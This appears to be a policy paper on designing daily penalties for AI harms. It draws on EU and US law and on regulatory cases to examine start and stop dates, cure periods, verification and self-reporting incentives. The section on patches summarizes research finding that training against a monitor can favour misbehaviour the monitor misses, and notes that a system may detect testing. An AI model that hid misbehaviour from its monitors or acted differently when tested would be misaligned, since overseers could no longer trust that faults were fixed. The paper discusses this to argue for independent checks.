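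Under Article 101, a developer with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million, whether its infringement lasts one day or 60. Authorities must consider duration when they set the amount, and under Article 99 they also consider the number of people affected and what the company did to reduce the harm. A slow response should therefore lead to a larger fine, but neither article specifies how much larger. A company deciding whether to roll back a system immediately cannot calculate from the text how much each extra day would add to its fine.

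The act is unclear about whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, mentions them once, in a sentence on what the Commission must consider when "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment." But the sentence that empowers the Commission to impose penalties refers only to fines, and the article sets no daily rate, so the Commission probably cannot impose periodic payments under Article 101. It can instead fine a developer that ignores its request to withdraw a model. Article 99 leaves member states to write their own rules on penalties and other enforcement measures, so national law could provide for periodic payments.

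### Pending federal bills

Most of the federal bills with published penalty clauses explicitly count violations by the day. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

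The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets several penalties:

| Breach | Penalty | Maximum for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the developer's own framework, or other transparency and reporting duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $60 million |
| Breaching duties on independent assessment (largest developers only) | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $60 million |
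| Operating without a current registration | $10,000 a day | $600,000 |
| Disobeying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | $600 million |

The bill would provide that each day a violation continues "constitutes a separate violation," a point that SB 53 leaves open. It would not settle how many violations a developer commits in a day. If a developer broke three commitments in its framework for 60 days, the Attorney General could count each commitment separately, much as EPA counts each pollutant under the Clean Water Act, and argue for a maximum of $180 million.

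The registration penalty is small for the companies it covers. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and a full year without registration would cost it $3.65 million. However, the Attorney General can also sue the developer for breaching the same section by not registering, and can seek an injunction.

The emergency-order penalty works much like a periodic penalty payment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk that certain kinds of incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The order must include a timeline for compliance, and a developer that complied in time would owe nothing under this clause. A developer that willfully disobeyed could also face criminal fines, and individuals could go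 to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing many of their own rules on catastrophic risk, though they could still regulate how companies use or deploy AI and protect minors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's frontier-model law and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, as the Act's targets. For a long breach of a safety framework, the federal bill might therefore replace a maximum penalty of $1 million with a maximum of $1 million a day.

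Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, released in June, also allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that this may be less strict than the state laws. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and the state laws do not clearly limit fines for a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so a state might find several violations in one day.

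That comparison depends on how courts count violations. The state penalty could be larger if they found three violations a day under state law, but if they treated a 60-day breach as one violation, the federal maximum would be 60 times California's. The federal draft is more predictable, and a developer would know that one more day of delay could cost it another $1 million.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a minimum daily penalty instead. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI. A developer that refused to take part, withheld requested materials or deployed a model without complying would owe "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation," with no maximum.

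Sixty days of violation would cost at least $60 million, and a judge could not reduce the amount for good faith. That could be a strong incentive to join the program but far too harsh for a company that handed over one document late. The bill defines deployment to include providing access to a model as well as releasing it. A court would therefore have some reason to treat the violation as continuing while users could reach the model, rather than ending on the release date as it would under the reasoning in *Homer City*.

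Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess. Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill. It would create a duty of care for AI developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not published a text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell whether a breach of that duty would count as one violation or as a new violation each day.

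### Penalties for harm and for paperwork

Few of these penalties depend on whether an AI system has hurt anyone. Colorado's SB 26-189 penalizes missing notices and records. The law it replaced, which never took effect, would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People who suffer discrimination can still bring claims under Colorado's civil rights law, but a deployer with complete paperwork would owe no penalty under SB 26-189 for running a biased tool for another month.

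Paperwork duties suit daily penalties because an authority can easily establish when a company published a document. But daily penalties for missing paperwork do little to speed up a rollback. Under a law that penalized only these duties by the day, a deployer that had filed every required document would owe nothing more for each extra day its system ran, however much harm the system caused.

The duty to follow a safety framework goes further, because a framework can contain promises about conduct. If a developer promised to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours of confirming a fault, a slower response would violate SB 53. But the developer decides whether to make that promise. The FRONTIER Act would limit this freedom by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, including for how developers respond to serious incidents.

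The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to respond to an independent assessor's recommended corrective actions, but would not expressly require the developer to carry them out. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations, and could owe up to $1 million a day if it sent no description. Regulations might require the developer to carry out the recommendations, and the government could issue an emergency order if the risk was imminent and catastrophic.

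The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a similar gap. The Energy Department would test a model and report the risks to its developer, but the bill does not require the developer to fix them. A developer could complete the program, release a model with a known fault and owe nothing under the bill's penalty clause.

Fewer laws deal directly with harmful uses. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, among other things. The EU bans certain manipulative and exploitative uses that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Minnesota's nudification law targets tools that create fake nude images of real people. These laws come closer to penalizing the harm itself, but an intent requirement like Texas's would exclude most accidental faults.

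Some proposals in Congress would also base liability on the harm. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). These damages would grow with the number of people hurt, so they could give a company a reason to stop the harm quickly even without a daily penalty.

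Most of the new state laws would probably not have penalized OpenAI for the sycophantic update of April 2025, even if they had been in force. SB 53 and New York's frontier-model law cover catastrophic risks. The Texas law requires intent to encourage self-harm, which OpenAI did not have. New York's companion law, if it covered ChatGPT at all, would have required a protocol for suicidal users and reminders that ChatGPT is not human, but would not have penalized flattering answers. States that want to penalize a similar failure still have to rely mainly on general consumer protection laws, most of which long predate chatbots.

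## When a daily penalty starts and stops

A daily rate produces a total only once the law fixes the first and last days. In the earlier example, the assistant's faulty update does $50,000 of harm a day. Suppose the penalty is also $50,000 a day. The harm begins on day 0, the deployer finds the fault on day 30, and the harm stops on day 35. The deployer could owe anything from nothing to $1.75 million, depending on when the count starts.

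A daily penalty could start when the harm begins, when the company knew or should have known of the fault, when an authority sends a notice, or when the company breaches an order. In the table's example, user complaints would have alerted a careful company on day 10. On day 32, an authority sends the company a notice and an order to end the harm within 14 days.

| Count starts at | Days counted | Penalty | Saved by finding and fixing the fault ten days sooner | Saved by fixing it one day sooner after finding it |
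|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset (day 0) | 35 | $1,750,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| When the company should have known (day 10) | 25 | $1,250,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Actual knowledge (day 30) | 5 | $250,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Official notice (day 32) | 3 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Breach of an order (day 46) | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Counting a daily penalty from the day the harm begins gives the deployer a reason both to monitor for harm and to stop it quickly. But the deployer also pays for days when even a careful company might have noticed nothing. The first day can also be hard to establish if a fault grew gradually over several updates.

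Starting the count when a company actually learns of the fault rewards it for not looking, even though this start date seems fairer. Suppose a second deployer runs the same faulty update without monitoring, and a later routine update removes the fault by chance on day 60. This deployer never learns of the fault and owes nothing, although its users suffered $3 million of harm. The deployer that monitored its system stopped the harm after $1.75 million and owes $250,000. Its monitoring cost money, triggered the penalty by revealing the fault, and left records that prove when the company knew. A company could also keep the penalty low by leaving complaints with junior staff whose knowledge a court might not attribute to the company.

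Adding "or should have known" removes most of this advantage. The unmonitored deployer would owe for 50 days, from day 10 to day 60. But the penalty then gives a deployer no reason to find a fault sooner than the authority would expect of a careful company. A deployer that found the fault on day 5 and took five days to fix it would owe $250,000, the same as if it had found the fault on day 10 and taken five days to fix it. The authority must also decide when a careful company would have noticed the fault. Records of early complaints help, such as the calls Optus customers made before the company acted on its 2025 outage.

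Starting the penalty at official notice gives it a start date that nobody can dispute, and the notice tells the deployer about the fault if it didn't already know. But a deployer that knows about the fault by day 30 and expects no notice until day 60 can delay the fix until then and owe nothing. The rule therefore works about as well as the authority's own detection of faults.

If the daily penalty starts only when the deployer breaches an order, each day of harm before the deadline adds nothing to the penalty. With a deadline on day 46, the deployer can start its eight-day patch on day 30 and finish eight days early, so the order gives it no reason to choose the more expensive rollback.

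### Cure periods

The effect of a cure period on monitoring depends on what starts it. Suppose the daily penalty runs from the day the deployer actually knows of a fault, but the deployer has ten days from its own discovery to fix the fault without penalty. A deployer that finds a fault through monitoring and fixes it in five days then owes nothing, so monitoring no longer puts it at a disadvantage. If the ten days start with an official notice instead, the deployer has a reason to leave a known fault unfixed until the notice arrives.

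Either way, the deployer's penalty is the same whether it finishes the fix on the first day of the cure period or the last. A 60-day period like the one in Colorado's AI law may suit a missing disclosure, but it would let the example fault do another $3 million of harm without penalty. For a chatbot, a cure period of a day or two would protect a company that responds promptly without rewarding one that waits.

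Regulators sometimes allow far longer. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that X got 60 working days to explain how it would stop misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, and 90 to submit a plan for its other breaches. The Commission would set a compliance deadline only after an advisory board had commented on the plan, and daily payments could follow after that. X still owed the fine for its past conduct, so this was not a true cure period, but X had many months in which continuing the violation added no daily payments.

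### Microsoft's 675 days

The largest periodic penalty payments discussed here came from an antitrust case. In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had illegally withheld the technical specifications that rivals needed to make their office servers work with Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to offer the specifications on reasonable terms. When Microsoft did not do so to the Commission's satisfaction, the Commission threatened to charge it up to €2 million a day from December 2005, almost 21 months after the order.

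In 2006, the European Commission imposed a first penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft for incomplete and inaccurate documentation (*Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft*). The payment covered 187 days at €1.5 million each, according to Reuters' *European Commission fines Microsoft 281 million euros for non-compliance*. The Commission also raised the maximum future penalty to €3 million a day. In February 2008, it imposed another €899 million because Microsoft had charged rivals too much for the specifications between June 21, 2006, and October 21, 2007. According to SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012), a court later cut this to €860 million because the Commission had allowed some restrictions on open-source products for most of that time.

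The Commission said it wanted a "speedy end to non-compliance" (EUbusiness, 2008), but Microsoft took 675 days from the start of the first count to comply. The dates suggest that the daily amount was only part of the reason it did. The maximum daily payment had not changed since August 2006, but Microsoft lowered its prices substantially in May 2007, twelve weeks after the Commission sent formal objections, and complied in October, five weeks after a court upheld the 2004 decision.

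The daily penalty may also have been too small. According to the European Commission's 2008 decision, Microsoft sold $4.58 billion of office server software in 2005, or about $12.5 million a day. The top penalty rate was €3 million a day, or about $3.9 million. Nobody knows how much of those sales depended on keeping rivals out, but if a third did, delay could have brought in more revenue than it cost in penalties. The law would have allowed up to €5.37 million a day, 5% of Microsoft's average daily turnover.

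### Meta in the Netherlands and Norway

On October 2, 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, and to keep that choice in place when they reopened the app. After two weeks, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that had sued, €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully. An appeals court then suspended the order until the end of December.

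According to the appeals court's later judgment, Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2026), Meta says it made the changes on January 6, 2026, 96 days after the order but only six days after the suspension ended. A penalty for disobeying an order encourages a company to time its work to the deadline. Still, Meta may not have been idle, since the appeals court accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic. The court also doubled the total cap to €10 million, because at €100,000 a day Meta would have reached the original cap in 50 days, too soon for the penalty to keep up the pressure. Dutch courts can also impose such penalties over AI systems, as one did over xAI's chatbot Grok.

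Norway's attempt to fine Meta daily shows what can happen when the legal basis is weak. In July 2023 its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioral advertising in the country. Meta missed the August 4 deadline, and Datatilsynet set a fine of one million kroner (about $97,000) a day from August 14, for up to three months. By then Meta had already said it would ask European users for consent. The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023) quotes an official who welcomed the promise but said Meta was processing data unlawfully in the meantime.

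The promise came after the ban and before the fine, so the fine itself cannot explain it, although Meta may have expected one. European regulators had also rejected Meta's legal justification that January. The fine does not seem to have ended the matter quickly, since the European Data Protection Board adopted an urgent decision on Meta's advertising on October 27, in the eleventh week of the daily fine. DPC (2023), an enforcement notice from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, put that decision into effect.

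Norway's privacy appeals board, Personvernnemnda, annulled Meta's daily fine in June 2024. The board's annual report, *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), explains that national law allowed daily fines only in domestic cases, whereas this was an urgent order in a cross-border case. The board awarded Meta's two companies about 3.8 million kroner in legal costs. The advertising ban stayed in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines*. A company that had predicted this outcome would have treated the penalty for each additional day of violation as zero. Legislators writing daily penalties into AI laws could prevent a similar result by stating whether the penalties apply to emergency orders and to foreign companies.

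### Companies that do not pay

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from photographs it collected online. In October 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had on them. EDPB's *Facial recognition* reports that Clearview had two months to comply and to prove it had done so. If it missed that deadline, it would owe €100,000 a day, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*.

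Clearview sent no proof, and in April 2023 the CNIL charged it €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the daily rate. When the CNIL announced the charge, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Clearview was still not complying and had paid none of its penalties. The company maintained that EU law did not apply to it. The daily penalty did not appear to change Clearview's conduct, and a higher rate would probably have made little difference to a company that did not expect to pay.

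Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has faced the same problem with much smaller amounts. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, and added a penalty of £100 a day. The daily penalty would run until 4chan answered, Ofcom finished a related investigation, or 60 days passed, whichever came first, so the daily penalties could total at most £6,000.

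In 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £450,000 for having no effective age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* gave 4chan until April 2 to comply, after which it would owe £500 a day until it complied or until June 1. A separate penalty for failing to assess the risk of illegal content was £200 a day for up to 60 days, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The daily penalty for lacking age checks could add at most £30,000 over 60 days, a fifteenth of the fixed fine, so 4chan already owed almost all of the penalty before the deadline passed.

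By October 6, 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, which is less than 2% of the total. Most of the others are small services based abroad, and Griffiths expects larger companies with British assets to pay more often.

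Some services have complied without a daily penalty. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that a pornography provider had introduced age checks, and fined it £700,000 for not having them earlier and £30,000 for not answering an information request. Both fines were fixed sums for past conduct. The case does not show which part of the enforcement process persuaded the provider to comply.

These cases probably make periodic payments look less effective than they are. A company that obeys an order before the deadline owes nothing and attracts little attention, so the best-known cases are mostly ones in which the threat failed. To measure the payments' effect, someone would have to compare all orders that carried a daily payment with similar orders that did not, and no such comparison appears to exist.

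### Who must prove that the harm has ended

When a daily penalty stops can be as contentious as when it starts. Under the Clearview order, the company had to prove that it had stopped, because the CNIL treated the absence of proof as a failure to comply. The Clean Air Act similarly presumes that a violation continues.

Requiring proof from the deployer seems more sensible for AI systems, because the deployer has the evidence and can easily collect more. But no test can show that a chatbot will never again give a harmful answer. If reviewers find no harmful answers in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. In an assistant with 200,000 conversations a day, that could still mean almost 200 harmful ones. To lower that upper limit to ten a day, reviewers would need to find no harmful answers in a sample of 60,000. A law therefore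 has to set a rate below which the penalty stops, or the penalty might never stop.

An authority might be strict about effort, as the Commission was with Microsoft. The Commission's 2008 decision held that "mere fruitless efforts" need not count in a company's favor until it complies. Microsoft had also offered to apply its lower prices retroactively, but the Commission gave it no credit for this because the earlier prices had probably already discouraged rivals from buying licenses. By the same reasoning, days of harmful advice would still count toward a deployer's penalty even if it compensated users later, although compensation might be a good reason to reduce the daily amount.

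The Commission gave Microsoft some credit for partial improvement. It took the company's lower prices from May 2007 into account when it set the total, but did not treat those months as compliant. The Dutch order against Meta was less flexible as written, since the full €100,000 was due for any day of incomplete compliance. Meta told the court that about 4% of users would not see the changes until mid-March because it was still checking for bugs. The court observed that this was a small share but a large number of people. Releasing changes gradually is good engineering practice, but a deployer would have a reason to skip it if the full rate applied until the changes reached every user.

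### Rollbacks, filters and patches

If the law defines the violation by what users receive, any measure that brings harmful answers below the permitted rate should stop the daily penalty, though some measures need more proof than others.

A rollback is usually the easiest fix to verify, because the deployer has records of how the older version behaved when it last ran. But the fault may be older than the update, as it was with GPT-4o, so the deployer still has to check the restored version for the fault.

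A filter blocks harmful answers but leaves the model able to produce them. It can end the harm while it works, but users may find wording that gets past it, and the harm returns at once if the deployer switches it off. It makes sense to stop the daily penalty while a filter is working but keep the duty to repair the model.

A patch that retrains the model is the hardest to verify. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to study what happens when developers lower an AI system's training score for misbehavior that a monitor detects. If the monitor misses some kinds of misbehavior, training can favor those kinds over the ones it catches. The monitor then raises fewer alarms although the misbehavior continues. Hochberg distinguishes such patches from filters, which leave the model unchanged and so do not by themselves push it toward misbehavior the monitor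 misses.

The argument is theoretical, and Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the model's conditions apply to the training of real language models. In a set of published training runs that Hochberg reanalyzed, large failures were less common where the training penalty was higher. The paper is also mainly about systems that cheat on tasks, which is quite different from a chatbot flattering people. Still, the argument gives a good reason not to stop a legal penalty just because the deployer's own monitor has stopped raising alerts. A deployer that retrained its assistant against a sycophancy detector might end up with flattery too subtle for the detector to catch, and sincerely report that it had fixed the problem.

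### Independent checks before the count stops

One remedy is to require someone other than the deployer to check the fix, using a test that played no part in making it. Hochberg recommends a monitor that developers use neither for training nor for choosing which version to release, and proposes that they report to an independent body whether this monitor later confirmed the repair. This can still fail if the monitor has the same blind spots as the tests used for the fix, or if the system detects that it is being tested. A checker who reviews a random sample of real conversations would avoid the second problem but would need to protect users' privacy.

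The Microsoft case offers a precedent. The Commission relied on outside technical advisers and on a Monitoring Trustee, a British computer specialist. Microsoft had some say in who judged it, because the Commission chose the trustee from a short list that the company had proposed. Microsoft could also read all the reports on which the Commission based its first penalty payment.

Confirming a fix takes time, and the law must decide who pays for that time. Suppose the deployer fixes the fault on day 35 and an assessor confirms it on day 45. If the penalty runs until the confirmation, the deployer owes an extra $500,000 because the assessor was busy. The deployer would still save $50,000 for each day it finished sooner, but it might choose the fix that was quickest to approve over the one that best protected users.

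A better rule would pause the count when the deployer declares the harm over, and make the pause final if the assessor confirms it. If the deployer declares the harm over on day 35 and the assessor finds on day 45 that the fault is still there, the ten days are added back and the count continues until a fix works. The deployer then has a reason to test its fix before declaring success, and a deployer whose fix works isn't charged for the time the assessor takes. The Commission did something close to this in February 2008, when it accepted that Microsoft had complied since October 22, 2007, and charged nothing for the four months in between.

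Containing the harm would have to be enough to pause the penalty, even before the fault is repaired. Finding and removing the cause of a fault can take months, as it did with GPT-4o, and a deployer that still owed $50,000 a day after a successful rollback would gain little by rolling back. The authority could set a separate deadline for repair and forbid the deployer to restore the faulty version until it passes the check.

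### Systems that come back

That restriction matters because a deployer can undo a rollback as easily as it made one. Ofcom has encountered this problem with websites. It can ask a court for an order disrupting a service's business, for example by blocking access from the UK, but Griffiths told the Lords committee that it can start the process only while the service is in breach. A site that blocks British visitors or goes offline is no longer in breach, and its owner can easily restore access. Ofcom suggested that Parliament could let it seek orders in advance against services like these.

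A daily penalty can reasonably stop when the harm does, since otherwise the company would gain nothing by ending the harm. An order to prevent the harm from recurring serves a different purpose and can remain in force longer. A legislature could also have the day count resume where it left off if the same fault reappears within, say, 90 days. If the penalty's rate rises over time, a deployer that switched a harmful feature off for a weekend would then return to the rate it had already reached instead of the lowest one.

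## Whether deployers look for failures and report them

The rules on when a daily penalty starts and stops matter only if an authority learns of the failure. The deployer usually learns first, and it can either report the failure or fix it without reporting it.

Suppose the assistant's faulty update has run for 30 days when the deployer finds it. The authority penalizes only one fault in four, so it has set the rate at $200,000 a day, four times the daily harm. If the deployer reports the fault, it owes $6 million. If it repairs the fault without reporting it, it has a one-in-four chance of owing that sum, so it would pay $1.5 million on average, $4.5 million less than if it had reported.

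Each additional day adds $200,000 to the cost of reporting but only $50,000 to the expected cost of silence. After one day silence saves $150,000, which a company might give up to protect its reputation. After 60 days it saves $9 million. Under a per-incident penalty of $500,000, with the same chance of paying, silence would save $375,000 however long the fault had run. A daily rate high enough to speed up a rollback therefore gives a deployer a strong reason to hide a fault that it has let run for weeks.

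### How large the discount must be

The authority can remove this reason by offering a self-report discount, which lowers the penalty for a company that discloses a violation before the authority finds it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the discount must be. In its model, a violator that reports pays r for certain, while one that stays silent pays s with probability p. It reports if r is no more than p × s. Here s is $6 million and p is one in four, so r can be at most $1.5 million, or $50,000 for each of the 30 days, which is a quarter of the normal rate.

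A discount of exactly 75% would not weaken deterrence, because the deployer would expect to pay the same amount whether or not it reported. A deployer that reports pays $50,000 per day, which equals the daily harm and is the right penalty for a fault that has not escaped detection. It still pays this amount for each extra day after the report, which is enough to make it prefer a rollback to a patch, since the threshold for that is $35,000 per day.

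The authority gains too, since it no longer has to search for the faults that deployers report. Kaplow and Shavell add that a company that dislikes risk is better off paying a smaller penalty for certain than risking a larger one. They think governments often miss these benefits by offering only modest penalty reductions for reporting, even where violators have a good chance of not being caught.

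The discount for reporting a fault should be a percentage of the penalty, not a fixed sum. If staying silent saves a deployer $150,000 for each day a fault has run, a fixed discount of $1 million would lead it to report a fault after six days, when silence saves $900,000, but not after seven, when silence saves $1.05 million.

But no single percentage suits every fault. If the authority would find an obvious fault 80% of the time, silence costs an expected $160,000 a day, and a 75% discount is far larger than it needs to be. If it would find a subtle one 5% of the time, silence costs an expected $10,000 a day, and the deployer will not report the fault if the discounted penalty is $50,000. Kaplow and Shavell suggest a larger reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence. An AI authority could similarly offer its best terms before users complain and worse terms afterward.

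Reporting can also bring lawsuits and bad press. If reporting would raise the deployer's expected losses from these by $500,000, the deployer will report only if the penalty is $1 million or less, about $33,000 a day. At that rate, it would rather spend eight days patching than roll back. The authority could limit the deeper discount to days before the report, charge $50,000 for each day after it, and require the report within a day or two of detection. Without the deadline, the deployer could pay the lower rate while it patches and report afterward.

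Instead of discounting the penalty for deployers that report, the authority could add a separate penalty for concealment. A deployer that reports a 30-day fault would pay $6 million at the full rate of $200,000 a day. If a deployer that hides the same fault has a one-in-four chance of being caught, its penalty would have to be $24 million for the expected cost of hiding to match the cost of reporting. The authority would therefore have to add $18 million for concealment.

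### What a silent company leaves undone

Reporting matters even after a company has stopped new harm by rolling back its system, because the company can often also repair the harm already done. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that polluters that do not report their violations pay for a cleanup only when an authority catches them. If they are persuaded to report, the cleanup happens sooner, and it happens even where the authority would not have caught them.

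For an AI assistant, cleaning up might mean telling users that they received bad advice, or warning other companies that rent the same model. A deployer can't do either in secret. Suppose a notice to users would cost $500,000 and prevent $2 million of further harm. A silent deployer sends the notice only if the authority catches the fault, so three times in four society loses the $1.5 million net benefit. The loss averages $1.125 million per fault, on top of the harm the fault did while it ran.

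### Audits that create evidence

A deployer often has to look for a fault before it can report one, unlike the violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model, who know what they have done. The search may produce the evidence that an authority later uses against the deployer.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company conducted an expensive internal review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would otherwise never have known about.

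Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines lead companies to investigate too little, for two reasons. First, a company that investigates may find harm that is too expensive to fix, and then it has only made itself easier to catch. Second, a company gains less than society does from finding and fixing harm. Suppose fines are just large enough that a company that has investigated expects to pay for all of its harm. A company that has not investigated is harder to catch, so it expects to pay less, and finding and fixing the fault saves it only that smaller amount.

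The same problem can make a useful monitor unprofitable. Suppose the deployer in the model currently finds faults after ten days. With a penalty of $200,000 a day and a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $500,000. A monitor would cut detection to six days, but its logs would raise the chance of paying to one in two, so the expected penalty would rise to $600,000. The monitor would prevent $200,000 of harm per fault, but the deployer would lose money by installing it even if it were free.

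The direct solution is to charge companies that investigate less than those that do not. An authority may not be able to tell which is which, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for signs it can observe. One is how it caught the company. In their example, the chance of catching a violation is 30% if the company has investigated and 15% if it has not. Revealing internal documents turn up in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated and in 20% of the others. The authority can make both kinds of company expect to pay exactly for the harm by charging 1⅓ times the harm when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it does not. (The article gives the first figure as one-third, but its own probabilities require 1⅓.)

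At $50,000 of harm a day, a deployer whose own logs revealed the fault would owe about $67,000 a day, and one that the authority caught by other means would owe $400,000. This reverses the usual incentive to keep few records. But deployers might keep just enough logs to qualify for the lower rate. An authority would also need decent estimates of all four percentages, which nobody has for AI.

Another of their proposals adds a fine for harm that the deployer would have fixed if it had known about it. The deployer then pays extra for its ignorance. If the penalty instead started only when the deployer learned of the harm, staying ignorant would save it money.

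Pfaff and Sanchirico are more doubtful than Kaplow and Shavell about discounts for disclosure. A company might disclose its minor violations to gain goodwill and divert attention from the serious ones. Some companies will also never investigate, so the authority must keep inspecting companies itself even if every company that finds a violation reports it.

### Evidence from pollution

Since 1995, EPA has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under the original terms, as Pfaff and Sanchirico summarize them, EPA waived the entire part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through a systematic audit program, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated with EPA. A company that met every condition except the systematic program got 75% off that part. EPA can still collect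 whatever the company gained by not complying. In 2000, it extended the disclosure deadline to 21 days.

The full discount is larger than it should be under Kaplow and Shavell's theory, because a company that reports pays nothing for the harm. Only the deadlines and having to give up its gains give the company a reason to hurry.

Two exclusions would matter for AI. The policy does not cover violations that cause serious harm, so a company with the most dangerous faults has the least reason to report them. It also excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. An AI law that copied the second exclusion and also required monitoring would leave few faults eligible for the discount.

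Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities that used the policy with others that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action, and if their state offered immunity for disclosed violations. Both results fit the theory, since a recent inspection probably makes a company think the regulator is more likely to catch it, and immunity reduces the penalty for what it reports. The first result also suggests that a discount cannot replace inspections.

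*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to comply better and have better environmental records than comparable facilities that did not. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities less. Companies choose whether to disclose, so those that did may have been planning to improve anyway. The researchers' earlier study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when they were under heavy surveillance, and less likely when they had poor records.

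However, Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported under the policy were mostly minor, such as missing paperwork. They had predicted this, but companies may also simply find more paperwork violations than dangerous leaks.

Companies and officials may also behave differently when they know nobody is measuring. Many US air quality monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which cover every day, to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the same places. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on days when the monitors ran. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions.

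A 1.6% difference is small, but a factory cannot easily change its output for one day in six. A deployer could switch on a stricter filter in seconds if it knew when an authority would sample its conversations. Unannounced random samples would prevent this.

### Reporting duties in AI law

Some AI laws don't leave reporting to the company's judgment. The table gives the main deadlines in the United States and the EU.

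| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York frontier-model law, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

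The text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the 15 days from discovery, so a company benefits from looking less carefully, as it does under the FCC's outage rules. Article 55 sets no number of days, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The deadlines that press accounts often attribute to it, 15 days or two for the worst incidents, come from the EU's code of practice, which developers choose whether to sign. Article 73 may matter little for now, because the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

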